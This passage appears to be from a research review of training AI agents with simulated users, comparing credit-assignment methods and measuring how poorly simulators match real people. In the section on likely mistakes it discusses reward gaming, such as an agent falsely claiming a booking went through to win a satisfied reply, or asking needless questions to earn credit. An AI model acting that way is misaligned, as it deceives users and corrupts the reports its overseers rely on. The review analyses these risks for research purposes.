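Phan and colleagues report that CSD raised the mean score, multiplied by 100, from 29.54 to 31.09. CSD scored higher with all nine users. However, their scores match an average weighted by the number of test tasks, which gives TravelGym nearly half the weight. TravelGym alone added about 1.7 points to the mean, more than the whole gain, so the other seven gyms together lowered it slightly. If the gyms were weighted equally and the refused PersuadeGym tests counted as zeros, the mean would rise only from 51.9 to 52.3.

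CSD scored higher with every user in TravelGym but lower with every user in IntentionGym. Coaching seems to have helped the agent book trips, but not ask about details missing from a vague request.

InfoPO did worse than plain GRPO with all nine users and, on average, in all eight gyms. This contradicts Kong and colleagues' results, where InfoPO beat UserRL's method everywhere. Phan and colleagues used a larger model and a different simulated user, and they may have spent less effort tuning InfoPO than their own method. The largest relative gap was in FunctionGym, where InfoPO may give too little credit to early trials. That can't be the full explanation, because InfoPO beat UserRL's method in FunctionGym in the original experiments. InfoPO's advantage over simpler methods remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison.

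### Needs, costs and likely mistakes

| Method | What it needs from the user | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|
| InfoPO | A reply | Scores each next action with and without the reply, which makes training take about 1.63 times as long |
| FACA | A reply and a label for the reaction | Almost none, because the simulated user writes the label with its message |
| CSD | A reply and a private thought | Writes a coaching note and scores the message again |

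CSD probably uses the most compute. Its coaching model could write up to 819,200 notes over 100 training steps, each with 512 conversations of up to 16 turns.

FACA takes few resources to run, but it can label the agent's turns unfairly. An airline agent gets −1 if it correctly refuses a refund and the customer objects, but +1 if it asks for a ticket number it could have looked up and the customer provides it. Customers gave a requested detail in 36 percent of the segments in one FACA run, so needless questions could earn a lot of credit.

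Crediting turns for user reactions also carries some of the danger that Williams and colleagues found in training on user approval. An agent that falsely says a booking went through may get a satisfied reply. FACA limits this risk by also checking the final database, and Zhao and colleagues give reactions a low weight so that the outcome usually counts for more. CSD's task rewards provide a similar safeguard, but they can't detect a false claim in PersuadeGym, where the reward depends on the user's stance.

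The methods also differ in how easily they could learn from real people. InfoPO could use people's replies as they are. FACA would need a program to classify each reply, since customers don't label their reactions. CSD would have to do without the private thoughts or ask people to write them down.

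## How far results with simulated users carry over to people

InfoPO, FACA and CSD learn from what users write or think, but in the experiments so far a language model produced all of it. Agents' test scores also come mostly from conversations with language models. How well these results carry over to real users depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them. Researchers have checked this by putting people in the simulator's place and by asking people to try agents trained with different simulators.

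### Why a chat model makes an odd user

Companies train chat models to be clear, patient and helpful, and the models tend to behave this way even when a developer tells them to play a customer. People who need help, by contrast, often forget details, answer half of a question or lose patience.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tau-Bench. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. A human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The return took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the person.

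Phan and colleagues describe a case in which being a good assistant makes a model worse at simulating a user. An assistant told an English learner that it had added missing commas, but its corrected sentences contained no new commas. The real learner thanked it and moved on. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had to write the learner's next message, and all three pointed out the mistake, which made their messages poor predictions of the learner's reply.

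### People in the simulator's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in Tau-Bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. Three people did each task. The group then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. GPT-4o, for example, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
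|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To compare simulators, the group scored each behavior as 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. An overall index combines these scores with how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

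DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the models, 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o, which played the user in the UserRL tests, scored 71.2, and GPT-4o-mini, which Kong and colleagues used, scored 72.1. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. This 14-point gap is about twice the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the corrected airline tasks. Most general-purpose models, when simulating users, made the agent's job easier than people did. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human speech made it harder, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

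Real customers could be even harder for agents to help, because the participants were following written instructions and the researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which someone had played the role badly. But someone with a real flight to change might explain the problem more carefully than a paid participant. The index also relies on crude word lists, which count a suggestion to try something else as a reaction to an error even if the agent hadn't made one.

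The participants also rated the agent, and their judgments often differed from Tau-Bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that passed. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the faulty answer keys, and some from participants who didn't notice a wrong change to an order. The check also doesn't measure whether a conversation was tedious. GPT-5.1's ratings were no substitute for people's, because they were much higher for how humanlike the agent was and higher for willingness to use it again.

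Phan and colleagues report a larger gap, of 19 to 21 points, for a newer agent, GPT-5.5. They give its success rate as 63.6 percent with real users and 82.4 to 84.4 percent when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. But the figure for real users probably comes from the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, in which people talked with GPT-5.2. Both that figure and the scores for agreement among people are identical in the two papers. If Phan and colleagues reused the conversations, part of the gap is due to the better agent rather than easier users. The 14-point gap is the safer estimate because it compares real and simulated users with the same agent.

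Human users can be easier for an agent than simulated ones. In a UserRL trial by Qian and colleagues, five PhD students played the user and tended to give the agent hints, which makes games such as TelepathyGym easier. Five students are too few to establish how much easier, and they probably know more about language models than most users do.

### Which people, and which tasks

A simulator can get the average success rate nearly right and still be wrong about particular tasks and groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 Tau-Bench retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by having GPT-4o play both agent and user five times on each task and counting the successes, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50 percent by design. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the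 customer, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, about five points below the simulated rate. The differences on individual levels were much larger. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and its success rate with people was 39.0 percent on tasks where its simulated rate had been 60 percent.

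Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. An agent that succeeds one time in five on average has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. Some of the "impossible" tasks would therefore also have gone better in a second round of simulated runs.

That problem can't explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same tasks:

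| American participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| Ages 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The gap between the two dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the Standard English speakers in the comparison were White and all the African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of AAVE speakers also had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

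A test with one simulated user would reveal none of this. The simulator also matched some groups less closely than others. Averaged across levels, success rates with the simulator differed from those with people by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 percent of the failures with people, where the user was usually responsible. A developer who studies only simulated failures might therefore work on the agent's tool calls instead of having the agent help customers notice that they left something out.

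Results also depend on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### One model, two TravelGym scores

Differences between simulators are one possible reason why scores vary so much from paper to paper. Several differences in setup could help explain why GPT-4o-mini's TravelGym score was 0.098 in the UserRL paper but 0.596 in the InfoPO paper:

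- The two groups used different simulated users. In TravelGym, the user model may also judge the agent's questions and searches, so a more lenient one would reveal more.
- One group may have allowed more attempts per booking, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score considerably in UserBench.
- The turn limits may have differed, as they did between UserBench and the UserRL experiments.
- The prompt, the tool format or the version of GPT-4o-mini may have changed. An agent that formats its searches incorrectly never sees the hotels.

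How questions are judged seems a plausible cause. GPT-4o-mini's other very low score in the UserRL paper was in IntentionGym, where a model also decides whether a question counts. GPT-4o-mini used the same tool well enough in TauGym and PersuadeGym. But a stricter judge should have lowered other models' scores too, and Qwen3-4B's untrained IntentionGym score was slightly higher in the UserRL paper than in the InfoPO paper.

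Changing the user's personality is unlikely to account for half a point. When Phan and colleagues tested five agents with nine user models, no agent's TravelGym score varied by more than 0.054. Fixed rules determine when the traveler gives a hint, so the user model has much less influence in TravelGym than in PersuadeGym.

The amount of training also differs between papers. Qian and colleagues' best Qwen3-8B agent trained on roughly 200,000 conversations and scored 0.573 in TravelGym, while Phan and colleagues' agents of the same size trained on about 51,000 and averaged between 0.13 and 0.17. Finding out what raised GPT-4o-mini's score would require rerunning it while changing one setting at a time.

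### Choosing a user for training

A simulator that is too easy inflates test scores, but developers can allow for that if they know about it. In training, the simulator also determines what the agent learns. If simulated customers always give complete answers, the agent gets no practice at asking for missing information.

Qian and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B as the simulated user in UserRL training. Training with GPT-4o helped more, but they considered Qwen3-32B a good low-cost alternative because the skills agents learned with it carried over to tests with GPT-4o. But both are chat models, so an agent that had learned to rely on polite and complete answers would have done well with either.

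An agent can't pass a strict check of the result just by pleasing the user. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, generated more than 20,000 tasks, each with a database and its correct final state. The agent earns a reward for each step that brings the database closer to that state. For example, it earns 0.25 for making one of four equally large changes the task requires. It receives a penalty for any action that breaks a rule. Together with an initial round of supervised training, this raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench from 40.7 to 79.5 percent.

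The simulated user decides what information the agent gets and in what order. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in Zeng and colleagues' example conversations, and another language model plays the customer in τ²-Bench. The agent clearly became better at following rules and changing databases, but it could also have come to depend on customers who state their wishes in an orderly way, which a test with simulated customers can't rule out.

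### A trial with 283 people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran the most direct test of whether the training user matters. They trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The first role-played a user with a given goal, which is the most common approach.
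- The second did the same, but each conversation opened with a real person's message.
- The third also received a random personality, such as an impatient one.
- The fourth had learned to write like a user from human messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Each training conversation had up to five rounds. Two language models graded it with access to the user's goal, which the assistant couldn't see. The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users, each with a checklist for a good answer. In the trial with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. They saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued from there for at least five rounds.

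| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing, random personality | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

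People saw no difference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the ordinary role-player. They preferred the assistant trained with the more humanlike simulator. That assistant also won 57.3 percent of its direct comparisons with the one trained with the role-player, with a margin of error of about four points.

This was not apparent from the training scores. The assistant trained with the ordinary role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that simulator. With the simulator trained on human messages, it improved only from 60.9 to 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. That second assistant also scored 88.7 with the ordinary role-player, although it had not trained with it. Testing an agent with a simulator it was not trained with can therefore reveal a weakness that is not apparent with its own simulator.

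Assistants trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-player were not significantly better than those trained with a smaller one. But enlarging the simulator trained on human messages from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised assistants' checklist scores from 60.7 to 64.8 percent. This may be because a larger role-player mainly writes more fluently, while a larger model trained on human messages imitates people more closely.

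The trial is strong evidence that the choice of simulated user matters, but it covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the humanlike simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and not significant in math or coding. The assistants didn't use tools, and language models, rather than a program, graded them. Suh and colleagues name Tau-Bench as a setting for future work. Participants compared only the first and fourth simulators, so it is unclear whether the two improved role-players would have impressed people.

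### Simulators that learn from human conversations

MIMESIS, the simulator by Phan and colleagues, applies the same idea to agents that use tools. It comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and its training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples.
2. It trains on 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. This teaches it to think privately before it answers.
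3. Reinforcement learning rewards it on 23 tasks in imitating people, plus one in which it has to act out difficult behavior with a customer-service agent.

The last task uses 13 kinds of behavior that the researchers found in the 2,155 conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others include adding requirements late and not answering a clarifying question. The simulator behaves normally in a third of the examples, so that it doesn't become difficult in every conversation.

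The larger version of MIMESIS scored 80.2 on Zhou and colleagues' measures, excluding the survey ratings, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5, 80.4 for an older simulator, Osim-8B, and 91.8 for people. MIMESIS came closest to the human success rate. That result is less certain if the human conversations involved an older agent, because MIMESIS would then have matched people only by making a better agent fail as often as a weaker one did with real users. In another test, a language model could tell MIMESIS from real people about 89 percent of the time.

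Agents trained with MIMESIS playing the user scored higher than agents trained the same way with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine other models played the user in testing. The mean scores were 29.54 and 26.10 out of 100.

The 3.4-point gain was uneven across gyms. Weighting each gym by its number of test tasks, IntentionGym and FunctionGym each contributed about 1.1 points, while TravelGym contributed only about 0.2 despite its large weight. Better clarifying questions in IntentionGym are what one would hope for from a more realistic user. But no language model plays the user in FunctionGym, so the gain there can't come from more lifelike replies in that gym. It could be a side effect of training in the other gyms, or chance.

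Nine user models are a better test than one, but they may all behave unrealistically in the same ways. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their agents' gains carry over to people.

### Difficult users who stay on task

An easier remedy is to tell an ordinary chat model to be less agreeable. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use fewer polite phrases, it became a better guide to some groups of people and a worse guide to others.

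A difficult simulated user must also leave the agent able to complete the task. According to Phan and colleagues, *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four difficult behaviors that still give the agent the information it needs. Without that information, an agent could fail because the task was impossible, and training would then discourage it from asking sensible questions.

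MIMESIS doesn't fully avoid this problem. In one retail task, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a lamp. A human participant playing the customer asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, playing the same role, gave them immediately. The smaller version of MIMESIS hesitated first, much like the human participant, but the larger one kept refusing and then asked for a transfer, so an agent that must identify the customer couldn't complete the exchange.

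The reward for difficult behavior may encourage this kind of exaggeration. It is

(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

where e measures whether the behavior appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n whether it seems natural, and c whether the conversation stays consistent with the task. A simulator that gets full marks on the first three and zero for consistency still earns 0.9. One could prevent this by multiplying the rest of the reward by c, so that a conversation that contradicts the task earns nothing. The simulator might then play safe and behave less like a person.

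### When part of the reply is missing

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this conflict by leaving the simulated user unchanged and hiding part of what it said. Each sentence in the user's reply had a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]" before it reached the agent, and the user didn't know which sentences were missing. The task and the user's knowledge stayed the same, so the agent could still recover the missing information by asking.

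The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with and without the missing sentences, then tested it both ways on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Training | τ²-Bench, complete replies | τ²-Bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
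| With 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Practicing with incomplete replies gave agents no clear advantage in handling them, and on τ²-Bench it made the agent worse at handling complete ones. Starting with complete replies and gradually hiding more didn't reliably help either, and neither did a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete. On ToolWOZ, the warning made agents ask five times as often after a missing sentence but changed their success by less than two points.

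The agents' main difficulty was keeping track of what they didn't know. They marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. Bao and colleagues therefore developed STAGPO, in which the agent writes down before every action what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. Training compares turns taken in the same situation across different attempts. If two attempts lack the date, the agent can learn that asking for it worked better than searching without it.

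With 40 percent of sentences missing, Qwen3.5-2B's success rate on ToolWOZ was 76.8 percent when trained with STAGPO, compared with 72.0 percent with ordinary GRPO. The improvement is promising but uncertain, because three runs of one configuration in the same study differed by up to 6.1 points. Unlike the GRPO agent, the STAGPO agent also started with a short round of supervised training. That alone can't explain the gain, since an agent that had the same start but was then trained with UserRL's method reached only 57.9 percent.

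Hiding sentences at random reproduces only one way people are difficult. A customer who finds a question intrusive withholds a particular detail and may become annoyed when the agent asks again, whereas the simulated user in these experiments politely repeats itself. Random gaps are still useful for testing whether an agent notices missing information, because the researchers know exactly which sentences were hidden.

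### Checking a smaller set with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks from every domain and level of difficulty. The main check is whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. If a trained agent beats an untrained one only with simulated users, its gain may be specific to them.

A modest trial can detect large errors but cannot confirm small differences. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants and had a margin of error of about four points. That is precise enough to detect the 14-point gap on Tau-Bench, but not to confirm a gain of one or two points from a new way of assigning credit. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many choices.
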